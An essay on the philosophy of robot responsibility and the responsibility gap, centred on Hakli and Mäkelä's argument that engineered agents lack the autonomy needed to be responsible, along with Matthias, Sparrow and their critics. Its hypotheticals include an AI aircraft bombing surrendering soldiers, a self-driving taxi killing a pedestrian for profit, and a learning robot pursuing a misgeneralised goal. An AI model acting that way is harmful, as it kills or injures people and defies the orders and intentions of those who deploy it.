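# Raul Hakli on robot responsibility and the responsibility gap

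## What a responsibility gap is, and the arguments of Matthias and Sparrow

A responsibility gap occurs when an autonomous system causes harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible. Philosophers have argued about such cases since 2004, first over learning elevators and robot pets, later over weapons and self-driving cars. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, philosophers at the University of Helsinki, think we cannot close the gap by holding the machine itself responsible. In papers from 2016 and 2019, they argue that even a robot with every capacity of a responsible adult would not be responsible for its actions, because those capacities were engineered.

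### Control, knowledge and two meanings of "autonomy"

Since Aristotle, philosophers have held that a person is responsible for an action only if she had control over it and knew what she was doing. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who injects the wrong drug from a mislabelled vial lacks knowledge. People normally excuse both, unless the driver had skipped an inspection or the nurse had ignored a warning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) adds a third condition, that the agent could choose freely, which is among the most contested in the field.

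These conditions concern a particular action, but responsibility also depends on what kind of thing acted. A dog controls its jaws, yet nobody blames it the way they blame an owner who set it on a neighbour. Philosophers reserve the term "moral agent" for the kind of agent that others can fairly praise or blame for what it does. The requirements for being one are unsettled. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, mention personhood, autonomy, consciousness, sensitivity to moral reasons and the capacity for emotion as frequent candidates. They add that most people in the debate think present-day robots do not qualify, whatever the exact conditions turn out to be.

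Autonomy is the candidate that causes the most confusion, because engineers and philosophers use the word for different things. Hakli and Mäkelä separate the two uses in their 2016 paper, *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*. Engineering autonomy is the ability to perceive, learn and act without continuous outside control, and a robot vacuum cleaner has a little of it. Moral autonomy is self-government by the agent's own values. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, whom they quote, describes it as a capacity to reflect on one's own desires and then either identify with them or change them. Hakli and Mäkelä illustrate the difference with an imagined robot that got bored with its factory job and now does mathematics. Skill at the factory job, however great, would not give a robot moral autonomy.

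Much of the trouble discussed below arises because a machine may have enough engineering autonomy for people to lose control of it, but lack the moral autonomy it would need to be a candidate for blame in their place.

### Matthias on machines that learn

The term "responsibility gap" comes from a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias, a computer programmer who became a philosopher. Most discussions of the gap now begin with this article, although the philosopher John Danaher called it "an obscure article in an obscure journal" (The Irish Times, 2023).

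In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias starts with how people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies in a manual what the device will do, and through the manual transfers control to the operator. Responsibility moves with control, so an operator who switches the device on accepts responsibility for what it does within the specification, while the manufacturer remains responsible for anything outside it. Even a candle has an implicit manual. Someone who burns the house down with a candle that works normally is at fault, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes.

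This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning in use, because nobody can specify in advance what it will do. Matthias describes the loss of control as gradual. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect it, so any error in it is the programmer's. A neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numerical weights, adjusted by example) has no such lines to read, so its maker has to infer what it has learned from how it responds to tests. With reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, the maker loses more control if the system keeps learning in use. Testing it beforehand is a poor guide to its later behaviour, because it will have changed by then. It also has to make mistakes in order to learn, so its creator must permit some.

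One of Matthias's examples is a system that controls sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor office tower and learns the building's traffic patterns. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, it should learn to leave idle elevators waiting there, then unlearn this when the conference ends. Suppose the system leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that she misses a meeting and the company loses a good deal of money. The manufacturer can reply that the system had altered its own parameters since it left the factory, and that no one there could have predicted or prevented this particular wait. There may be a mathematical proof that the system will eventually minimise overall waiting time, but it would not show how long any one person will wait on a given day. The operator did not choose the behaviour either. Matthias concludes that blaming either of them would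 be unjust. He also thinks that society will not give such machines up, so these cases will become more common.

The elevator manufacturer did not foresee this particular wait, but certainly foresaw that there would be waits. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warnings, but sets this aside as "a different point". A critic could say that it is the main point, since drug companies also know rates of harm and not individual cases, and people still ask them whether the rate was acceptable. Matthias answers that a statistical fact about elevators is no guarantee against errors and so does not help with the question of responsibility. That seems to demand more foresight than people ask for elsewhere.

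Matthias accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents and that society absorbs the cost. His example is a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars that falls into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive from Earth. Learning machines worry him because the harm comes from a decision in the control software, where people expect to find someone in charge, and because the class of such harms keeps growing. He mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes his argument look broader than it is, since the law can make a manufacturer pay without finding it at fault.

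### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, raised the same question about killing rather than a missed meeting. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. He stipulates that the orders were clear and there was no targeting error. The machine had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or that the bombing would frighten the soldiers looking on. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

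Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can bear responsibility for each death. He says that to kill people without anyone answering for it is to treat them as vermin, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who decided and why. Individual accidents will sometimes leave no one responsible, but in his view nobody may use a type of weapon that typically does so.

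He begins with the programmer, who is to blame if the design team was negligent. But there may have been no negligence. The makers may have told the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

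Sparrow also argues against holding the commanding officer responsible, though the officer looks like a better candidate. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target and is responsible for the resulting deaths. Sparrow grants that this reasoning works for existing weapons, and would still work if autonomy meant only that a weapon was somewhat unpredictable. But autonomous weapons are promoted for their ability to choose their own targets well. If the weapon really chooses the target, the officer does not, so the more the weapon chooses, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choices.

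The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine. Sparrow holds that to call someone responsible is to say that punishment or reward would be appropriate, so it must at least be possible to imagine punishing a machine. He considers docking its wages, restraining it, sending shocks through its damage sensors and destroying it, but argues that none of these would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that could move people to pity, or to remorse if it later proved innocent. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person. Its destruction would then matter as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of using robots to avoid risking soldiers.

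Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act on their own decisions and are not fully under their commander's control, yet do not understand what they do well enough to deserve punishment. He thinks autonomous weapons will be in the same position for the foreseeable future. The comparison may weaken his argument, because many people would say that someone who arms a child is responsible for whom the child shoots, since the child cannot be held responsible.

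Sparrow concludes that deploying such weapons is unethical unless someone can be responsible for their life-and-death decisions. As things stand, an army that deploys them wrongs either the people the weapons kill, who have no one to hold to account, or the officer who takes the blame for something outside his control. Requiring a human to approve each strike would avoid the dilemma, but Sparrow doubts that the requirement would last, because combat is getting too fast for human decisions and the radio link to the human is an obvious target.

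Sparrow's claim that punishment requires suffering is open to a simple objection. Courts punish companies by fining them, barring them from public contracts and occasionally dissolving them, and the company feels none of it. If this is real punishment, then punishment does not require suffering, and Sparrow loses his reason for denying that a machine can be punished. He could answer that a fine hurts shareholders and frightens managers, whereas docking a robot's wages hurts either nobody or its owner, who then bears the penalty. This answer has some force, but people say that a company deserved its fine even when everyone who did the wrong has left. Sparrow also allows in his notes that punishment meant to reform an offender may not require suffering, though he holds that retribution and deterrence do.

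Even if the reply succeeds, it removes only one obstacle. Sparrow says that children cannot connect the punishment with the crime, and the same would be true of most machines whether or not they could suffer. Hakli and Mäkelä see a more general weakness in arguments that rest on a capacity robots lack, because engineers can promise to add that capacity to the next model. They therefore grant the robot all such capacities at the start of their own argument.

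### Sharing the responsibility, and a recent doubt

Matthias and Sparrow consider the candidates for responsibility one at a time, but responsibility might belong to several people together. In the 1980s, a computer-controlled radiation machine called the Therac-25 massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causes included software errors, inadequate testing, overconfidence and poor follow-up of accident reports, and investigators found it hard to blame any one person. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Responsibility for the overdoses was scattered, but many of those involved could have acted differently.

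In the introduction to their 2019 paper, Hakli and Mäkelä describe how people who hand decisions to learning machines give up both control and knowledge of what the machines will decide. It therefore seems, they write, that designers, builders, owners and users cannot meet either of the two conditions of responsibility, control and knowledge. Sharing responsibility does not seem to help much, because no group of people has the missing knowledge and control either. On this reasoning, no one seems to be responsible for the outcome.

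The repeated "seems" matters because they are only setting up the problem here. The thesis they go on to defend is about robots and groups that include robots. They do not argue here for the step from individuals to collections, and it is not obviously right. A test team may know how often a system fails, and an operator may know the site where it will run, so together they might foresee a harm that neither could foresee alone.

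In his 2025 article *AI and Responsibility*, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener goes much further and holds that these cases have too many responsible people. He understands responsibility as answerability, which means that others can properly ask a responsible person to account for her conduct. On his view, a person is responsible if she caused the harm and had a prior obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if she was not at fault. His model is Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. If the driver shrugged and called it bad luck, he would wrong the parents a second time. They are entitled to an answer, even if all he can say is that he did his best and failed.

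Kiener then supposes that the lorry drives itself. Software engineers wrote the code that steers it, a quality team tested it, compliance officers checked it against the standards, designers decided which alerts the user would see, and the user was supposed to stay alert. He concludes that many such agents are answerable for the harm, and that the practical difficulty is deciding what to do with so many.

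Kiener's argument is persuasive about answerability. It is less clear that it removes the gap Matthias and Sparrow had in mind, because Kiener has changed what responsibility requires. His lorry driver can still escape blame by showing that he took due care, and presumably the engineers can too. Sparrow wanted to know who should stand trial for killing the surrendering soldiers, and he still would not know if everyone on the project said they had done their best. Kiener acknowledges that most philosophers do not recognise answerability without fault as genuine responsibility, and he offers his view as the best explanation of such cases rather than as a proof.

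Others want to revise the concept of a responsibility gap. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, calls it defective and would replace it with two concepts, one for the difficulty of identifying who is to blame and one for misplaced control. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace the whole dispute to an older one about what makes an agent responsible. Some philosophers think that facts about the agent, such as its control or autonomy, settle whether it is responsible, and that blame should follow those facts. Others, following P. F. Strawson, think that the practice of holding one another responsible is what makes people responsible. Oimann and Tollon found no one who held this second view and believed in the gap. They put Sparrow in the first group, and by their test Hakli and Mäkelä belong there too, since their argument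 that robots are not responsible rests on robots' lack of autonomy.

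## Why Hakli and Mäkelä say robots cannot be responsible

Philosophers who deny that robots can be responsible usually argue that responsibility requires a capacity robots lack. Sparrow names the capacity to suffer, and Hakli and Mäkelä list several others. Daniel Dennett requires higher-order intentionality, the ability to have beliefs and desires about one's own beliefs and desires, and he saw little evidence of it in the robots of the 1990s. Raffaele Rodogno requires moral feelings and an understanding of when they are appropriate. Christian Neuhäuser doubts that robots can evaluate actions from a moral point of view.

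Hakli and Mäkelä think this is a good strategy in general. But roboticists have claimed that they can build almost every capacity on the list, so Hakli and Mäkelä grant the robot all of them. Their robot is conscious and has emotions. It understands the consequences of its actions, reflects critically on its values and adopts those it thinks are best supported by reasons. They argue that even this robot is "not necessarily" responsible for what it does, because it matters how it came to have these capacities.

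### The comparison with groups

Hakli and Mäkelä begin by comparing robots with organised groups such as committees and companies. Like robots, these groups are human creations, and they can reason, sometimes better than any single person. Animals are a less useful comparison because they lack the rational abilities for which people hold one another responsible. They do share sentience with humans, so comparing robots with animals tends to lead to the separate question of how people should treat robots.

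In *Collective Responsibility* (2013), a doctoral dissertation that collects his earlier articles, Mäkelä argues that only human beings can be morally responsible. One of the articles, from 2007, is a reply to the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that some groups have minds of their own. To illustrate Pettit's view, suppose the three members of a hiring committee agree to hire only someone good at both teaching and research. Omar thinks the candidate is good at both, Ben thinks she is good only at teaching, and Carla thinks she is good only at research. If they vote on teaching and research separately, she passes each vote by two to one and gets the job, although two of the three members think she should not.

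Mäkelä grants for the sake of argument that such a committee is an agent, but argues that it would still be unfair to hold it responsible. He suggests a comparison with children, who are also agents. In Hakli and Mäkelä's summary of the reasons, the committee can reach a decision that most of its members reject only because the members adopted a procedure that allows this. The members also gave the committee its purpose, which is the core of its values, and the procedure is its only form of critical reflection. The committee can act only through its members, and each of them remains in control of her own part.

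Hakli and Mäkelä acknowledge that only some of this applies to robots. Engineers give a robot its purposes, much as members do for a committee. But a robot can keep acting after its engineers have left, while a committee can do nothing without its members. The robot has engineering autonomy, so nobody can say that its makers still control its actions. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore need to show that giving the robot its character in the first place is enough to rule out the robot's responsibility.

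### Ann and Beth

Hakli and Mäkelä draw here on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who defends a history-sensitive account of autonomy in his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*. On this account, a person's autonomy depends partly on how she acquired her values and capacities.

Mele imagines two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful reflection she values many other things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and brainwashers to give Beth the same hierarchy of values and erase her competing values. Neither woman knows what he has done. Beth now loves working long hours, and when she reflects on whether she should live this way, she concludes, as Ann would, that she should.

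Mele judges that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Since the two now have the same relevant psychology, the difference must lie in their pasts. Some philosophers reject this. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) quotes Harry Frankfurt's view that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it fits with the rest of her character, it makes no difference how she came to have it. A reader who agrees with Frankfurt about Beth has no reason to accept what Hakli and Mäkelä say about robots.

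Hakli and Mäkelä think that programming a robot is closer to what the brainwashers did to Beth than to the way people normally acquire their values. But the brainwashers destroyed a life Beth had chosen, while a new robot has no earlier values to lose. This difference matters because Mele now defends his view mainly with cases like Beth's. In one, an exceptionally kind woman who worked hard to become kind wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer. The condition he draws from such cases excuses people if their earlier values ruled out the action, they were responsible for having those values, and they lost them to sudden manipulation. A new robot meets none of these requirements.

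### Values that an agent cannot shed

The part of Mele's theory that does fit robots concerns pro-attitudes, meaning desires, values, preferences or goals that incline an agent to act. A pro-attitude is unsheddable if the agent's psychological make-up leaves her unable to remove it or weaken it much, and unable to take steps that would later allow her to do so. A smoker may be unable to stop craving cigarettes by an act of will, but her craving is not unsheddable if she could bring herself to enter a clinic that would cure her.

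Mele counts an unsheddable pro-attitude as compelled if the agent did not arrange the compulsion herself. Someone who pays a hypnotist to give her a permanent disgust for cigarettes may be unable to get rid of the disgust, but it is not compelled in his sense because she arranged it. On Mele's view, a compelled pro-attitude is not authentically the agent's own.

Mele imagines a devil who creates an agent with unsheddable pro-attitudes already in place. The agent identifies with them and has reasons for doing so, which the devil also supplied. Mele thinks it reasonable to regard these pro-attitudes as compelled, even though the agent had no prior control over its mental life for the devil to override. He says the same about agents who already exist when someone engineers their pro-attitudes but do not yet have any control over their mental lives.

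Hakli and Mäkelä put the robot's designers in the devil's place. Their argument can be set out in seven steps:

1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous, at least to some degree.
2. An agent lacks the autonomy that responsibility requires when its actions are rooted in compelled pro-attitudes.
3. A robot must have some pro-attitude before it can learn or do anything.
4. Its designers supply this pro-attitude, and the robot cannot shed it.
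5. The robot's basic pro-attitudes are therefore compelled.
6. Everything the robot later learns and does is rooted in them.
7. The robot is therefore not responsible for what it does.

Step 2 extends Mele's condition from having a pro-attitude to acting on it. This extension depends on step 6, because a single compelled value does not normally excuse everything a person does. If the brainwashers had only made Beth fond of chess, she would still be responsible for how she treated her students. Hakli and Mäkelä say the robot is different because compelled pro-attitudes guide all its learning and, through that, its later behaviour.

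The standard reply to the claim that a programmed machine cannot be free is that genes and upbringing shape people too. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of determination matters. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, quotes a passage from their 2019 paper allowing that an agent could be autonomous even in a deterministic universe, where earlier events fix every later one. Its choices would have to come from its own authentic goals and values.

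### A robot that learns

Step 6 may look doubtful, because robots can learn to behave in ways that surprise their designers. Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap depends on this unpredictability. If the designers did not foresee what a robot would come to value, perhaps those values are its own.

Hakli and Mäkelä reply with the example of reinforcement learning. A robot that learns this way tries out actions, receives numerical rewards set by a rule called the reward function, and adjusts its behaviour to get more. Suppose a warehouse robot gets a point for every parcel it delivers and loses ten for every collision. Over several months it may find routes that nobody showed it, learn to avoid the loading bay at noon and start clearing boxes from the aisles, all because these behaviours earned it more points. Without an objective, the robot would do nothing and have no motivation to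 learn. The designers chose that objective, and the robot seems unable to give it up. So learning gives the robot new habits and perhaps new goals, but not moral autonomy.

Hakli and Mäkelä contrast robots with an imagined man whose tyrannical father, a soldier, passes on his own values to him. The son becomes a mercenary, but after a couple of years of killing he grows uneasy, goes through a long crisis, gives up nearly everything he had believed in and becomes a peace activist. He did not choose the values he grew up with, but he was able to shed them. They ask whether anyone could even imagine this story with a robot in his place. The warehouse robot could abandon a route, but it is much harder to see what would lead it to give up the goal of delivering parcels.

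Chandra Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, develops this idea with the example of an agent whose reward function ranks cheese above grapes. The agent might choose grapes by accident, or because it does not know where the cheese is, but it cannot choose them knowingly and competently. It cannot learn to prefer them either, since the reward function is the standard by which it learns. Adding a second reward function that selects the first does not solve the problem, because the agent cannot revise the second one. Making the target "whatever morality requires" does not help either. Another agent might start with "whatever your selfish interests require", and it could then work out what morality demands without being moved by it.

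Sripada concludes that no agent built this way is truly responsible for what it does. If human beings are also reinforcement learners, which he considers an open empirical question, they are not responsible either. Hakli and Mäkelä would not welcome this result, since they want to explain a difference between robots and people.

### Whether the robot wants its reward

In this argument, Hakli and Mäkelä assume that the reward function represents what the robot wants. They justify this by taking what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means treating a system as having beliefs and desires when this helps to predict its behaviour. Sripada likewise says that the reward function captures the agent's aims.

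But in many systems the reward function is a piece of code that scores the robot's behaviour during training, and a separate algorithm uses the scores to adjust the robot's neural network. Engineers can delete the scoring code after training and the robot will behave as before. If the robot then wants anything, the want must be in the network, and it may differ from what the designers rewarded. Suppose that every delivery door in the training warehouse was green. The robot may have learned to take parcels to green doors. If so, in a warehouse with blue delivery doors and a green door on the broom cupboard, it would take parcels to the cupboard. An observer could predict this better by assuming that the robot wants to reach green doors than by assuming that it wants to deliver parcels. The intentional stance therefore does not always support treating the reward function as the robot's pro-attitude.

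Sripada has a partial answer. His claim concerns only agents that know what their actions are worth and make no mistakes, and the reward function would predict such an agent's behaviour very well. With enough learning, an agent approaches the behaviour that earns the most reward, but real robots fall short of it, especially in places unlike those where they trained.

He also allows that a reward function may determine less of what a robot cares about than it seems to. His example is a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team. Nobody is born wanting the Lions to win, but a person born to enjoy athletic displays and the company of a father and friends may become attached to the team, and its victories then become rewarding in themselves. If robots can form attachments in a similar way, their designers may choose the reward function without knowing what the robots will end up caring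 about.

Given these points, the argument from engineered values can still work, but only if it is revised. The robot did not choose its liking for green doors, and may have acquired it before it had any control over its mental life. This is close to Mele's extended devil case, except that nobody intended the result. Hakli and Mäkelä infer from how reinforcement learning works that the liking is unsheddable, but this no longer follows. If the robot's wants are in its network, someone would have to find out whether that particular robot can change them.

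### Engineered values and unsheddable values

In the reinforcement learning example, the robot's basic values have two apparent defects. People installed these values, and the robot cannot get rid of them. Hakli and Mäkelä mostly treat the two defects together, but an agent's values could have either one without the other.

Mele describes an agent, Athena, who comes into existence by magic with a full set of beliefs, desires and values, and who can shed any of them. He argues that, other things being equal, nothing prevents her from holding her values autonomously. He does not claim that Athena is possible. On Donald Davidson's theory of thought, for instance, a being with her origin would have no thoughts. But if she is possible, then an agent can start with values it did not choose and still be autonomous. A robot that could shed any of its values would seem to be in the same position,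 unless it matters that engineers chose them.

Another of Mele's thought experiments is closer to the case of a manufactured robot. Technicians grow a human body that has never been conscious and give it the complete psychology of a normal adult, including false memories. This person can live for no more than a minute, and has to make a morally significant decision in that time. Mele says he is agnostic about whether the person is responsible for the decision. So Mele, whose theory Hakli and Mäkelä rely on, does not claim that being manufactured rules out responsibility on its own.

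Values can also be unsheddable even if nobody engineered them. Hakli and Mäkelä say their argument does not require that other agents program the robot, because on Mele's account compulsion can have a source that is not an agent. A robot that got its reward function through random mutation and selection, with nobody choosing the result, would therefore be no more responsible than a programmed one. Yet they also write in the same paper that robots cannot be responsible "because they are designed and programmed by other agents". Gudmunsen takes this sentence as their position and calls it the Design Hypothesis, the claim that design always deprives an agent of the autonomy that responsibility requires. That is a fair reading of the sentence, but the reinforcement learning argument depends at least as much on the robot's inability to shed its values.

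Each version of the argument has a weakness. If the designers are the problem, the argument covers every robot that people design, but Mele's theory gives it little support. If the problem is that the values are unsheddable, Mele's theory supports the argument, but the argument would not apply to a robot that could revise its own values. Hakli and Mäkelä would also have to explain why evolution does not compel human values in the same way.

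### From a diagnosis to an impossibility

Hakli and Mäkelä are cautious about how much their 2016 paper proves. They say they cannot give necessary and sufficient conditions for being a moral agent. They describe their aim as "diagnostic", meaning that they want to explain the common intuition that robots are not responsible rather than settle whether it is true. They suggest that robots get their character from manipulation "by practical necessity", which leaves open that some robot might not. They end with a different explanation, which they leave for future work. On this explanation, morality may matter to people partly because they are weak and have to struggle to do the right thing, and robots may be too consistent to be moral in the full sense.

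Three years later, in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä make a stronger claim. They argue that robot responsibility is conceptually impossible because products of engineering cannot have the autonomy that moral responsibility requires. In the abstract of a talk based on that paper, Hakli distinguishes two meanings of the question whether AI can be responsible, and says that AI research can be responsible but AI agents cannot.

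To show that responsible robots are impossible, and not just that today's methods produce robots with unsheddable values, Hakli and Mäkelä would have to show that no robot could ever be like Athena, able to shed the values it started with. The reinforcement learning example does not show this, because a robot may need an objective to start learning without having to keep it for ever. A robot with a single reward function would have no reason to give it up, since it would have no other standard by which to judge it. But a robot with several independent values might use some of them to criticise the others, as the mercenary presumably did. Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that designers would have supplied all these values too, but they would then be relying on the claim that design itself rules out autonomy, which Mele's treatment of Athena does not support.

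## Functionalist views of machine agency and critics of the argument from design

Hakli and Mäkelä base their argument on a robot's history, which many philosophers who write about machines ignore. These philosophers hold some form of functionalism about agency, the view that something is an agent because of its organisation and what it does, whatever it is made of. On this view, a robot with the right organisation is an agent even though engineers built it.

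### What functionalists claim

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders set out an early version of the functionalist view in 2004. They hold that a machine can be a source of good and bad actions, and so a moral agent, if it interacts with its surroundings, acts independently and can change its own rules. They do not think anyone can blame it, because machines "lack a psychological component" (quoted in Courtenage, 2023, *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*). If a program wrongly stops a thousand people's disability payments, then on their view it has done something bad but is not responsible for it. Hakli and Mäkelä can accept nearly all of this. They differ over the term "moral agent", which they would not apply to the program because they reserve it for agents that others can fairly blame.

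In a 2006 paper, the philosopher John Sullins goes further, claiming that a robot can be a moral agent without being a person. The robot must be largely independent of its programmers, behave in ways that people can explain only by crediting it with good or bad intentions, and act as if it understood its responsibilities to others. Such a robot would have responsibilities of its own, so Hakli and Mäkelä have to reject this view. Sullins also compares robots with dogs, a comparison that Balogh (2019) disputes in *Probing Networked Agency*. Dogs are an awkward example because breeders selected much of their character, and Gudmunsen regards them as a borderline case of design.

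Christian List approaches robot responsibility by comparing robots with companies. Gogoshin (2021) summarises his view in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*: an agent is responsible if it can make moral judgements about its options and act on them, can get the information it needs, and has enough control to choose. A company can meet the first condition by having an ethics committee. List sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not meet all three, and thinks that only investigation can show whether a particular system does. He would not give such systems the full protections that people have, because they are not conscious. By 2019, Hakli and Mäkelä held the opposite view, that a responsible robot is conceptually impossible. They also start by comparing robots with groups, but Mäkelä had already denied that groups are responsible.

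Gogoshin, who was also at the University of Helsinki, begins with how people hold one another responsible. They cannot see each other's reasons, so they respond mostly to behaviour. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to see the end of a match. His friend's resentment hurts, which makes him less likely to do it again, whether or not he ever understands why promises matter. Gogoshin argues that people program one another in this way, and that these practices require only that someone can reliably behave as moral norms demand. A robot that could do so would therefore be responsible and would belong to the moral community.

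Gogoshin agrees that the robot would lack moral autonomy, but rejects the first step of Hakli and Mäkelä's argument, that responsibility requires such autonomy. Gogoshin says that adults who constantly break moral norms lack the capacity that makes people responsible, even though others treat them as responsible. The same would presumably be true of a robot that constantly caused harm, so the account has the odd result that a well-behaved robot would be responsible for a rare lapse while a dangerous one would be responsible for nothing. Gogoshin concedes that robots cannot feel guilt, but replies that an agent can be responsible even if there is never any point in blaming it.

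Asking what responsibility is for can lead to the opposite conclusion. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) assumes that people hold one another to account to maintain or improve their society, and concludes that only humans should count as moral agents. A government office that blames its software makes the responsibility gap harder to see without closing it.

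In *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2024; journal version 2025), Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein divide responsibility between people and machines. Following Dennett, they treat responsibility as a role that a society assigns to encourage good behaviour. Someone who delegates a task to an AI system gives it part of that role. They describe a trading program that seeks the highest profit within limits, built in by its engineers, on where the money may come from and where it may go. They say the program should also check its decisions against moral rules before it acts. It is then responsible for doing its task ethically, while humans keep ultimate responsibility for the whole arrangement. Since Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues say that the program's share of responsibility is not about blame, Hakli and Mäkelä could accept the proposal and object only to the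 word "responsible".

### Whether the past matters

Functionalism about agency does not threaten Hakli and Mäkelä's argument, because they already grant their robot every capacity a functionalist could ask for. They disagree with List and Gogoshin about whether two agents with the same present organisation can differ in responsibility. Mele's Ann and Beth are such a pair after Beth has been brainwashed. Anyone who judges responsibility by present organisation alone has to treat the two women alike, so excusing Beth means accepting that an agent's past matters, and the robot's past then has to be considered as well.

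Courtenage, a computer scientist at the University of Westminster, presses this point against List. List counts something as an agent if observers find that it behaves like one. But observers could watch Beth for years without learning that someone had planted her desires, so Courtenage concludes that List's method cannot identify the agents whom manipulation excuses. List could correctly reply that we can know a robot had designers without watching it, but once he takes the designers into account, he is no longer judging the robot by its behaviour.

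Courtenage distinguishes limiting what someone can do from controlling what he wants. In an example adapted from his, a schemer wants Tom to make Zoe suffer. The schemer lets Tom decide how, and will step in only if Tom is about to spare her. Tom may still be responsible, because he may be doing exactly what he wants. But if the schemer has altered Tom's mind so that he cannot conceive of doing anything except hurting Zoe, Tom is not responsible.

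Courtenage argues that designers do to a machine what the schemer does to Tom's mind. They give it a goal and a way of weighing its options, because otherwise they could not be sure that it would do its job. Adding randomness does not free the machine, since the designers decided that it should choose at random and then act on the result. Letting the machine rewrite its own code does not free it either, because it would judge every change by standards that came from the original design.

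Founders design companies, so this argument seems to excuse companies too. Courtenage thinks it does not, because companies consist of people whose wills the founders did not design. A board whose members care about the environment can adopt environmental goals that never occurred to the founders. A machine has users and developers, but they are not parts of it. Mäkelä, by contrast, holds a committee's members responsible and excuses the committee, because it can act only through them.

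Courtenage lists *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* among his references but does not discuss it, so his argument parallels Hakli and Mäkelä's but does not develop it. It is also less absolute. He imagines a robot whose general goal is to make humans happy by being happy itself, and which must learn how to do this from the happy people it meets. He thinks such a loose design might leave the robot free enough to be responsible, though he admits he cannot say where the threshold lies. Hakli and Mäkelä have less reason to make this concession. Although the robot's goal is vague, engineers chose it, and if the robot cannot shed it, everything it learns about happiness still depends on a compelled pro-attitude.

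Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) answer Hakli and Mäkelä directly in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*. They describe Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. One night, in a narrow lane, he sees a man lying in the road and runs him over, because stopping would take time and nobody will find out. Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose only goal is profit, does the same in the same situation. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Travis is ruthless and that it is fitting to disapprove of him, even if an unhappy childhood or tampering by neuroscientists made him that way. Such a history might make it unfair to punish him, but he would still be ruthless. They say the same of Tesber, and conclude that its programming does not exempt it from this kind of blame.

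They leave open whether Tesber could ever deserve to suffer for what it did, and say that the two views do not conflict if Hakli and Mäkelä are talking about deserved blame. Hakli and Mäkelä probably are, since they ask whether it is fair to hold a robot responsible. This reading also limits what the reply can do about responsibility gaps, because calling the aircraft ruthless would not tell the bereaved relatives in Sparrow's example who should stand trial.

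Altehenger and colleagues' argument also requires that Tesber literally wants profit. On one theory they use, to want something is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward. This theory implies that if engineers switched off the taxi's learning before putting it on the road, it would want nothing, even though it would still run the man over. Altehenger and colleagues would then need a different theory, on which to want profit is to be disposed to do whatever seems likely to bring it.

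One can also resist Hakli and Mäkelä by denying that a responsible agent's values must be authentically its own. In *Moral zombies*, Carissa Véliz holds that people can be responsible even if they are inauthentic. She still thinks that algorithms cannot be responsible, but her reason is that they are not sentient.

### Genes, upbringing and the designed zygote

Even if the past does matter, Hakli and Mäkelä have to show that engineering differs from genes and upbringing, which nobody chooses either. They associate this objection with Sullins and reply that the kind of determination matters, because a robot's goals are not authentically its own. This reply draws on compatibilism, the view that a person can be free and responsible even if earlier events fixed everything she does.

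Gudmunsen argues that this reply does not answer the objection. It would answer someone who thought that determinism rules out responsibility, but he reads most of the objectors as compatibilists themselves. They ask why a robot's values should be any less its own because they come from engineers, when a child's values come from genes and parents. Saying that the robot's values are inauthentic only repeats the claim they are questioning.

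Compatibilists have two standard replies to stories about agents whose minds someone else has shaped, which Michael McKenna calls hard-line and soft-line. Hard-liners say that the agent is still responsible. Soft-liners excuse the agent, so they have to identify something that distinguishes it from ordinary people. Frankfurt takes the hard line on Beth, while Mele takes the soft line because the brainwashers overrode values she already had.

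That explanation cannot be used in a design case, a thought experiment in which someone plans an agent's character before the agent exists or can choose. In one version of an example by Derk Pereboom, neuroscientists manipulate a character called Plum as an adult, and he kills someone called White. In another version, which is a design case, they program Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly, and years later he kills White. The philosopher John Martin Fischer excuses Plum in the first version but not in the second, because he thinks the selfish reasoning in the second may be Plum's own.

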